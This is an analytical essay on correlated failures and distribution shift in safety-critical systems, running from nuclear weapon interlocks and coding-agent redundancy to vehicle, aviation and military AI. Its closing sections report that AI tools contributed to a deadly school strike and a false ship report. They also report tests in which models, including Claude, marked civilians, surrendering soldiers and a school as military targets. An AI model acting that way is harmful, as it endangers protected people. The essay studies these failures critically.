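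Multiplication gives the right answer within the hard inputs, since a half times a half is a quarter. The error comes from multiplying averages taken over both easy and hard inputs. Likewise, if each strong link fails at most 1 time in 1,000 in every type of accident, and nothing else connects their failures, then both fail together at most once in a million in every type, and therefore in any mix of types. An average rate of 1 in 1,000 over all accidents would not guarantee this.

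Suppose 1 accident in 10,000 involves a fire so hot that both links are certain to fail. Each link's average failure rate rises only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.1 in 1,000, but the chance that both fail is now at least 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. The weak link solves this problem because, in such a fire, it makes the weapon unable to detonate before the other two links fail. With the hardest accidents excluded, multiplying the two links' failure rates is much easier to defend.

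The two links could also fail together if they used the same unique signal, because one stray copy of it could open both. Mueller and colleagues therefore require different sequences with as little overlap as possible. They also treat two sequences as alike if swapping the As and Bs in one would give the other, because a wiring fault could make that swap.

### Programs that fail together

N-version programming, the software method that Eckhardt and Lee analysed, usually takes the majority answer of several programs. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) recount the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Twenty-seven students at two universities, who did not communicate, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program passed 200 preliminary tests.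 On a million random cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. A few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations, caused most of the joint failures.

The result led to a long dispute about what it meant for the method. A defender could argue that the students made similar mistakes because they worked from the same specification and many had taken the same courses, and that experienced teams with different backgrounds might have made more varied ones. Hatton argued in 1997 that voting among several versions can give useful gains even if their failures are not independent. That is compatible with Knight and Leveson's result, which rules out multiplying the failure rates but does not show that a second program is useless.

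Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the preliminary tests. On a million random cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of these joint failures occurred where the specification was difficult or ambiguous, so changing the programmer might not have prevented them.

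Voting still helped on average. The average program failed about 387 times in the million cases, and a majority vote among three failed about 131 times. If failures had been independent, the average group of three would have failed less than once. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. The remaining 5,452, nearly a third, failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more than the average single program.

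In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on 224 programming problems with twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages or prompts.

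Models that answer questions directly also share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of questions. If their mistakes were independent, this would happen only about once in 33,000 questions, even if each model got half of all questions wrong. Some of the 1.6% may have faulty answer keys, but a system that accepted an answer only when all 15 models agreed could still let serious mistakes through.

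*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. Some correlation is unavoidable because an unlikely event surprises every good forecaster. The human figures should include that effect too, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

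Better models may make this problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same basic design. One possible reason is that accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining mistakes fall on the same hard ones. A company that replaces both of its models with better ones would probably see fewer errors overall, but the second model might catch a smaller share of the first model's errors.

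### Which principles a learned system can supply

Isolation has to come from hardware. Donnell defines a safety feature as predictable only if engineers can identify, analyse, test, control and verify the properties it relies on. A metal barrier's thickness and melting point are such properties. Nobody can yet derive a neural network's response to an unfamiliar scene from its millions of internal settings in the same way. For a factory press with a camera that checks whether workers' hands are clear, isolation could be a gate with a switch that cuts power to the motor whenever the gate is open. No mistake by the camera's software could then start the press while someone was reaching in.

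Incompatibility depends on the sender and the receiver, so a learned system could in principle carry the signal between them. It would have to pass on one event at a time and have no access to the sequence. A language model that had been trained on the sequence or could look it up would break the second condition. Without such access, it would be in much the same position as a damaged cable, and a strong link that locks at the first wrong event would give it only one attempt. Hardware would have to enforce both conditions, because an instruction not to store or guess the sequence works only if the model follows it.

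A learned system can imitate inoperability by refusing to answer when its confidence is low. But confidence is less reliable than a melting point because it can stay high on unfamiliar objects, as classifiers' confidence did on the pictures in ImageNet-O. A temperature fuse or a timer that cuts the power does not depend on the model detecting a problem.

Shutting down must also be safe, as it is for a bomb but not for every machine. When Waymo's cars stopped during the San Francisco power cut, some blocked emergency vehicles. A melted weak link makes a bomb safe by disabling it, but an aircraft in flight has to keep working until it lands.

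Learned systems can provide only partial independence. Two models may catch some of each other's mistakes, but engineers have to test them together to measure their joint failure rate, which again takes millions of trials for a target of one in a million. Two strong links don't need those trials because engineers have physical reasons to expect them to fail independently. For two models trained on similar data, the evidence suggests that failures are correlated.

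Pairing a model with a different kind of device is more promising. Suppose the press camera misreads 1 scene in 1,000 overall but 1 in 10 when steam fills the room, and the gate switch fails 1 time in 1,000 with or without steam. Multiplying the overall rates gives a one in a million chance that both fail. In steam, the chance is 1 in 10,000, and a factory where steam is constant would have that rate all the time. A conditional target for steam would have to use the camera's rate of 1 in 10. If nobody has tested the camera in some condition, the safe assumption is that it always fails there, and the gate switch would have to meet the whole target alone.

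## Numerical safety targets for road vehicles and aircraft

Most nuclear weapons never go through an accident, but cars and airliners spend millions of hours a year in rain, darkness and heavy traffic, so their regulators tend to set failure limits per hour of use. An hourly limit averages over all the conditions a vehicle encounters, so whether the vehicle meets it depends on how common each condition is. Road regulators deal with this mainly by restricting where and when a vehicle may drive itself. Aviation regulators set a separate limit for each dangerous failure and use agreed probabilities for some kinds of weather.

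### The operational design domain

An operational design domain is the stated conditions in which an automated system is meant to work. For a robotaxi, it might be the surface streets of one city, by day or night, in any weather except snow. Under the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer sets the limits of the domain and the vehicle must recognise them, including limits on rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and type of road. At the edge of the domain, the vehicle must carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", slowing to a standstill in the safest possible place. This can still cause harm if hundreds of vehicles do it at once, as Waymo's cars did in the power cut of December 2025.

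A domain lists conditions but not how common each will be. If the road camera's domain includes fog at dusk, then the coastal town and the desert town are both inside it, although the camera fails far more often in the coastal town. A domain can keep a system away from untested conditions, but it doesn't determine the deployment distribution.

Some of the regulation's requirements avoid this problem because they apply in every condition. If another road user cuts in at a closing speed of 60 km/h, an ordinary automated car must avoid a collision whenever it has at least 1.64 seconds before impact, whatever the weather. The 1.64-second threshold assumes the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Tyres can't grip ice well enough to brake that hard, so a manufacturer would probably have to leave icy roads out of the domain.

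A system that operates in a narrower domain can be held to a stricter requirement. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted a limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type for cars that park themselves. While parking, these cars may go no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in their path.

### Hazards without a broken part

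ISO 26262, the main international standard for analysing what happens when a car part breaks, includes numerical targets for random hardware faults. At the strictest level, these faults must endanger people less than once in 100 million hours. But a working camera can still miss a white lorry against a bright sky. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards like this one, which arise when the specification is incomplete or the system doesn't perform well enough.

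The standard uses the term "triggering condition" for a circumstance that exposes such a weakness, such as low sun that hides the lorry from the camera. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. They can redesign the system to handle a known hazardous scenario, or exclude that scenario from the domain. They have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios through road tests and simulation, and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

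That argument is vulnerable to distribution shift. The reflection that the camera always misread, which was 200 times as common on a new road, could be an unknown hazardous scenario on both roads. Engineers might search the old road, find nothing, and correctly conclude that the risk there was small. Their conclusion would not hold on the new road, even though the unknown scenarios would be the same.

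ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI components. It treats training data as part of the design, so developers have to specify what the data should cover, look for gaps and keep checking their assumptions once the vehicles are in use. Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer chooses an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate for a given type of crash, and derives a validation target from it, such as a number of hours to drive without such a crash. Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 sets one failure rate for all vehicles.

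### One death in ten million hours

A footnote in the European Union's regulation suggests an "indicative" criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport in the same domain. The March 2026 amendment left this footnote unchanged.

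The indicative rate is measured in deaths, not failures or crashes, so a crash that kills ten bus passengers counts ten times, and injuries don't count, even if they leave people paralysed. At that rate, a million vehicles that each drove for an hour a day would kill about 37 people a year. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, wanted the regulation to cover serious injuries too. It also asked for criteria stricter than current accident rates, because the EU aims to halve road deaths and serious injuries this decade.

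By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a fatal crash to show that such crashes are no more frequent than one in 10 million hours. A thousand vehicles driving day and night would take almost three and a half years to drive that many hours. Since the criterion concerns vehicles about to enter the market, the evidence has to come mostly from simulations, track tests and design analysis.

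A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. It must also have an audited safety management system, prove that its test environments are credible, and monitor its vehicles in use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft rules by the law firm Sidley, explains that manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, instead of meeting a single performance figure. In a meeting record on the website GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group also said the rules rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on safety cases and monitoring.

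Each country still has to bring the global technical regulation into its own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety regulator, explains that a country may decline if it gives written notice of the reason.

The comparison with a competent human also needs to specify the driving conditions. In thick fog, a competent driver might drive very slowly or not set out. A system that drives through the fog as well as most people could therefore still take a risk that a competent driver would avoid.

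### Leaving the domain unnoticed

Some of the risk comes from conditions outside the domain. Suppose a vehicle leaves its domain once in 10,000 hours, for example because fog forms faster than forecast. It fails to notice 1% of these exits, and 10% of the unnoticed exits kill someone. The rate of fatal crashes is then:

1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000 per hour

If each crash kills one person, this uses up the EU's entire indicative figure and leaves no allowance for deaths inside the domain.

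The exit rate is the easiest of the three factors to measure. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day would have about one exit from the domain a day, and weather stations would record many of the causes. The share of unnoticed exits that are fatal is harder to measure, because the fleet would have an unnoticed exit only about once in 100 days. But engineers can simulate what happens after an unnoticed exit, or assume that every one is fatal, which makes the estimate only ten times higher.

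The 1% miss rate is the hardest factor to estimate. A vehicle that fails to detect the fog won't log an exit, so its records leave out the misses. It may also be relying on a camera obscured by the fog to detect it. Engineers can stage exits on a test track, and about 300 without a miss would support a limit of 1%, but they can stage only the kinds of exit they have thought of.

This factor can also change greatly from one place to another. Suppose heavy rain, which the vehicle always detects, causes 99 in 100 exits, and blowing dust, which it never detects, causes the rest. In a region with the same amount of rain, but where dust causes as many exits as rain does, the vehicle leaves its domain about twice as often. It also misses half of its exits instead of 1%, so fatal crashes are 99 times as frequent. To prevent this, a conditional target, such as at most one fatal crash per 1,000 exits,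 would have to apply to dust separately.

### Waymo's crash record

A company with enough vehicles on the road can count crashes directly. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares their crashes per million miles with those of human drivers. The ranges in the last column are 95% intervals, calculated from crash counts on the assumption that the human rate is exact.

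| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The first row has the widest range because it rests on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

The comparison group is people driving passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for crashes not reported to the police. It can't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so Waymo is being compared with existing traffic, a lower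 standard than the competent driver in the UN rules. Waymo compiled these figures itself, but it has published the data, and its methods have been peer reviewed.

Waymo's record is encouraging for a new city with similar roads and weather. Its rate of injury crashes ranged only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across the five areas, while the human rate ranged from 1.95 to 6.71. Littlewood and Strigini applied Laplace's rule of succession, (n + 1)/(n + 2), to a company's past products. Applied to Waymo's five areas, the rule gives a 6 in 7 chance that Waymo would also have a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers in a sixth city, if that city were of the same kind. But Waymo chose where to operate, and according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), its cars drive only on urban roads it has already mapped.

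Data from a single city can provide very little evidence about serious crashes. Waymo had none in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which it lists as a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. By the 3/n rule, Waymo's true rate there could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22.

The record provides no direct evidence about driving in snow. None of the five areas gets much snow, and Waymo acknowledges that neither its own data nor the human data include it. Reweighting old crashes therefore can't show how the cars would perform in snow. Once the cars do drive in snow, an average could also hide poor performance there. Suppose 1 mile in 20 in a new city is snowy and the rates in the table otherwise apply. Waymo's cars could then have injury crashes in snow at more than 90 times their current rate, and their overall rate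 would still be no worse than that of human drivers.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), fails to detect when its cameras' view is degraded. The system steers and brakes by itself, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Because the system relies entirely on cameras, Tesla added software that should detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the view and warn the driver.

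NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's system either didn't recognise common conditions that had impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA also found further crashes in similar conditions, in which the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an improved detector in June 2024. By Tesla's own analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes.

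NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 and in March 2026 upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the last stage before the agency either closes a case or seeks a recall. In July it sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August, according to an Electrek report carried in Chinese in 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). One request concerns an internal Tesla document about radar, which the company stopped fitting to some models in 2021. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as continuing and covering 3,203,754 vehicles.

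Investigators can't calculate the detector's failure rate from nine crashes among 3.2 million cars. NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. To estimate the share of missed warnings, investigators would also need to know how many times the cars drove into glare or dust and gave a warning in time.

The driver is the backup when the software misses something, but the two aren't independent. Digital Trends points out that people tend to become less watchful when a car handles routine driving well. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports that a congressman wrote to the US transport secretary about 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. The videos don't show how common this is, but they suggest one way that better performance in clear weather could make a missed warning in fog more dangerous.

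### Aviation's one in a billion

Regulators of large passenger aircraft require each catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would probably destroy the aircraft or kill many of the people on board, to have an average probability below about 1 in a billion per flight hour. AMC 25.1309, guidance from the EU's aviation regulator EASA, explains where the number came from. Historically, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of their systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potential failure conditions that would be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share of the risk:

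1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The overall accident rate and the share of accidents caused by system failures came from accident records, but the figure of 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft was an assumed round number. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour, would average one catastrophic failure per million flight hours, ten times as often as the regulators intended.

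EASA's guidance also gives probabilities for some kinds of weather. It treats ordinary icing as certain, so a fault that is catastrophic only in ice must meet the one-in-a-billion limit by itself. For a gust at the limit of what the aircraft is designed to withstand, the agreed figure is 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. If gusts and faults are independent, a fault that is catastrophic only in such a gust could be present 1 hour in 10,000. The guidance lists no accepted figure for lightning strikes, so designers can't use their rarity to justify a more likely fault.

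Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that no test can show that software fails this rarely. Aviation regulators assign each program an assurance level based on the harm it could cause, rather than asking for a failure rate. At the strictest level, developers must trace every piece of code to a written requirement and test it thoroughly. This tracing doesn't work for a neural network, because no written requirement explains why one of its millions of internal settings has a particular value.

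A 2024 EASA concept paper sets out an approach called "learning assurance". Developers define an operational design domain for the learned component itself and show that the training and test data cover it. They also estimate how well test performance will carry over to new inputs, and monitor whether inputs in flight stay within the domain. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

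The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying machine learning in aviation. It was still a draft at the end of 2025. The draft concentrates on models that developers train in advance and then freeze. A frozen model always gives the same answer to the same input, so as long as the right answers don't change either, a new route or season can change only how often the aircraft encounters inputs that the model gets wrong.

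None of this brings a learned component's own error rate down to one in a billion. If a camera-based runway detector is wrong once in 10,000 landings, designers have to make sure its mistakes are not catastrophic, for example by checking its output against an instrument that doesn't depend on light.

### Errors and attacks in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4 covers accidental failure from errors, faults and inconsistencies within a system or its environment, and lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible remedies. Paragraph 5 covers attacks by outsiders who try to exploit a system's weaknesses, for instance by tampering with its training data or crafting inputs to make it fail.

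The Act doesn't use the term "distribution shift" here, but paragraph 4 would cover fog on the coastal road as part of the environment. It would also cover some feedback, since the developer of a system that continues to learn after its sale must reduce the risk that the system's biased outputs will distort its later inputs. A company therefore can't satisfy Article 15 by showing only that its system resists attacks, which is sensible because that resistance carries over poorly to natural shift.

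Article 15 sets no numerical threshold. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but a single figure that is adequate for a buyer in the desert town could mislead one on the coast. Buyers would need a figure for each important condition, or at least a description of the mix of conditions in the test.

An EU amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses, such as safety components in road traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, but the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI under the laws for those vehicles.

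### Discipline and false precision

One argument for numerical thresholds is that without them, developers decide how much risk other people should bear. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that a democratic society has to set the threshold, while engineers estimate whether a system meets it. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who recommended that nuclear power should never expose anyone to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. They also reject average human performance as a threshold for safety-critical AI, because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people do.

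A numerical target can also improve a design even if nobody can verify that the design meets it. Almost no single part can meet a one-in-a-billion target, so aircraft designers have to provide backups and consider what could disable all of them at once. A manufacturer that only has to show an absence of "unreasonable" risk has more freedom to rely on one camera.

Critics can object that such targets rest on assumptions. Aviation's limit assumes 100 failure conditions, and the calculation for leaving the domain assumes that 1% of exits are missed, which is largely a guess. If the true share is 20%, the result is wrong by a factor of 20, but "1 in 10 million" looks just as exact. A manufacturer under pressure to reach the target may also adjust the factor that is hardest to check.

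A fleet can also lower its average death rate per hour without making any road safer. Suppose its cars cause two deaths per 10 million hours in city traffic, twice the EU's indicative rate. If the company adds the same number of hours on quiet roads where its cars almost never kill anyone, the average falls to about the indicative rate, but city streets are no safer. Separate limits for each kind of road would prevent this, although each limit would need its own evidence.

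Targets become easier to check once a fleet is large. A million vehicles each driving an hour a day accumulate 30 million hours in a month. If they were killing people at ten times the indicative rate, a regulator could tell after that month, but about 30 people would already have died.

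## Military AI in conditions it was not tested for

An army can't test a targeting system in a war that hasn't started, whereas a robotaxi company can test its cars on the streets where they will later carry passengers. The army's test data come instead from exercises, firing ranges and earlier campaigns, so some distribution shift is almost certain even if the enemy does nothing to cause it.

According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), the US military has used machine vision in targeting since 2021, including to identify targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, it also used large language models to identify and rank targets. It adopted these models much faster than anyone could test them for combat. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* contrasts this with Waymo, which spent years collecting driving data and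 still operates only in areas it has mapped. Nobody has done the same for autonomous weapons.

A crisis also changes how heavily people use a system. In the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets, or one every 86 seconds. War on the Rocks reports a total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Suppose ten analysts are on duty around the clock and a thorough check takes one of them an hour. They can check 240 targets a day, which may be plenty in peacetime. On a day with 1,000 targets, they must skip 760 or spend less than 15 minutes on each, so more mistakes get through even if the targets are no harder to check.

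### Where shift becomes attack

An enemy also changes the conditions, often without having the model in mind. Armies used nets and branches to hide vehicles from pilots long before automatic targeting existed. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, said in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are all still camouflaged.

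A net that hides a tank from human eyes counts as distribution shift for the drone's software under the response test, because the crew would hang it regardless of the software's weaknesses. Jamming that blocks the radio link of every drone in the area also counts as shift. The Brennan Center reports that fairly basic jamming easily foiled autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine. Drones with better image recognition would have faced the same jamming.

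Fighting can itself make the failures more common. Suppose a drone faces 100 tanks and recognises 90% of the 80 in plain paint and 10% of the 20 under nets. Its operators destroy the 74 tanks it recognises, which leaves 8 in plain paint and 18 under nets. If its recognition rate for each kind stays the same, the drone will recognise only about 35% of the survivors on its next pass, even though no crew has changed anything, because most of the remaining tanks are under nets.

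This shift resembles the one caused by drivers responding to the traffic forecast. The new mix of surviving tanks depends on the drone's software, but it is fixed for a given drone, so a tester could estimate it. The shift becomes an attack when the surviving crews notice that netted tanks last longer and put nets on the rest. The drone's recognition rate then drops to 10%, and if the makers train the drone to recognize netted tanks, the crews will look for another way to avoid recognition. Recent footage from the front still helps if the enemy adapts slowly, but an army preparing for its next war has no such footage.

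### False alarms in early warning

The best-known failures of military warning systems under unfamiliar conditions involved no enemy action. On 5 October 1960, an American radar station at Thule in Greenland, in service for only a few days, reported a large missile attack on North America. Its radar had picked up the Moon rising over Norway. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, far longer than an echo from any missile within range, but nobody had set up the equipment to reject such late echoes. Officers doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

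Sunlight caused a similar mistake on 26 September 1983. Soviet satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle, near the edge of the Earth's disc, so that a rising missile's flame would stand out against dark space and reflected sunlight would stay out of view. But that night the Sun, a satellite and some high clouds lined up in a way the designers had not planned for, and the system reported one launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. Ground radar showed nothing, and he later explained that a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles.

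Both were natural hard inputs, like the dragonfly photographs. Nobody had altered them to cause a mistake, and anyone can look up the time of moonrise in an almanac. The problems were hard to foresee, but once the designers knew about each one, they could fix it permanently, because the Moon does not respond to a change in the radar.

How much an alarm means depends on how often real attacks occur. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an attack is 1 in a million per day, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 100,000 per day, and the system detects every real attack. The ratio of false alarms to true ones is then:

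(1/100,000) ÷ (1/1,000,000) = 10

An officer who hears the alarm should think it ten times as likely to be false as true. If some unusual condition, such as low sun on high clouds, makes false alarms ten times as common, there will be a hundred false alarms for each true one under that condition. The system will still give a false alarm on only 1 in 10,000 such days, which might look excellent in a test report.

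In a crisis, the chance of an attack also rises. If it rises to 1 in 1,000 per day while false alarms stay at 1 in 10,000, there are ten true alarms for each false one, and the same signal from the same equipment is now probably correct. Nobody has the data to estimate the chance of a nuclear attack, so the officer has to guess the most important number. Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, when relations with the United States were very bad. An officer who reasoned mainly from the political news could easily have believed the alarm.

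A second kind of sensor helps more than a better guess. Ground radar, for example, is not set off by sunlight reflected from clouds. If it independently showed missiles in only 1 in 1,000 of the satellites' false alarms, then even in bad light both systems would give a false alarm together only once for every ten real attacks. But waiting for radar uses up part of the missile's flight, which lasts about half an hour, because ground radar can detect a missile only once it has risen above the horizon.

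A warning system's record can't establish a rate this low either. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 820 years without a false alarm to show that false alarms occur on no more than 1 day in 100,000.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN investigators put the death toll at 157, including about 123 children, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, while Iranian state media reported 182. An official told NPR that a preliminary military assessment found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) had found no final public accounting, and what is known of the Pentagon's inquiry comes from officials who spoke to reporters.

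The school had once been inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Military Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images showing that the school was walled off from the compound sometime between 2013 and 2016. The main American targeting database still listed the site as military. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, a New Indian Express article that draws on Bloomberg's account of the inquiry, reports that an analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database.

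This drift took two forms. For any person or program that relied on the database, the input stayed the same while the right answer changed, which is concept shift. A system that examined current satellite pictures would have received a different input, because the new walls, separate entrance and playground were visible from above. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes a similar point about the people involved. Without comparing new pictures with old ones, reviewers had little reason to doubt the record.

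The war may also have drawn targets from a part of the database in worse condition than the rest. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that President Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority, but that the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles and to other countries. The building next to the school belonged to the Guard's navy. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 100 naval records and 1 in 10,000 missile records are badly out of date. If peacetime reviewers draw 5% of their checks from naval records and the rest from missile records, they find a bad record about once in 1,700 checks. If half of the targets in a war are naval and the rest are missile targets, about 1 in 200 has a bad record. Among 1,000 targets, that is about 5 bad records, compared with fewer than 1 at the peacetime rate.

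Early accounts of Minab blamed factors other than AI. Semafor's sources, former military officials, blamed people and the old data that people had maintained. Santoro argues that anyone who consulted the database would have reached the same conclusion, and so classes Minab as a failure of information rather than of the system. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares it with two American strikes, one on an Afghan medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in Kabul in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

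According to Bloomberg's September account, summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials involved in the inquiry said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements could be true. If the staff thought Maven checked the age of the records and Palantir thought the staff did, then nobody checked it.

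Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly prompted users to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored the prompts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Bloomberg's sources also mentioned the short time to finalize targets and cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians.

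Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Military Times describes it as ranking targets inside Maven, while the New York Times reported that it does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. No public evidence shows that any AI system picked the school by itself. The reporting supports only the narrower claim that an old record entered a process that AI had greatly sped up, and in which some people trusted the software to catch errors it may not have been checking for.

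Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Whether that helps depends on the data the AI uses. A program that reads the same database will repeat that database's mistakes, but one that compares recent pictures with old ones might detect a playground.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In another case, in spring 2026, an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly flagged a Chinese vessel as carrying nuclear weapons components, and American forces nearly boarded it. The Daily Caller News Foundation attributes this account to the Pentagon. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, told the outlet that, according to public reports, an analyst seemed to have used a chatbot to help write the document. He said the chatbot was not a targeting tool and probably shouldn't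 have been used that way.

There is less evidence here than for Minab. It supports the claim that AI helped produce a false report with serious consequences, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot invented the cargo, misread a document or repeated someone else's mistake, each of which would need a different remedy.

The case does show how a general tool can end up in a use that nobody tested. A chatbot that summarises documents well may process thousands of harmless reports before an analyst asks it about a suspicious ship. Ships that carry such components are rare, so most of the tool's flags may be false, as with missile warnings. If 1 ship in 100,000 carried them and the tool wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, it would be right about 99.9% of the time but still raise about a hundred false flags for each true one, so its flag alone would be a poor reason to board a ship.

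### The Vals AI tests

Later in 2026, Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI models, tested whether models from eight developers would mark military targets in pictures. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov showed the models computer-generated battlefield scenes from three kinds of drone and asked them to draw boxes around the targets. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and civilians in some scenes. Several models, including Anthropic's, marked soldiers who were surrendering.

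A second test used real satellite photographs of Minab from 2024 and 2025, in which the wall between the school and the compound was visible. According to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, the researchers asked models for military targets and counted a mistake when a model drew a box covering the school or marked a point inside the building's outline. Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of responses, about twice the highest rate for any other company's model. OpenAI's three models never marked it in response to plain requests.

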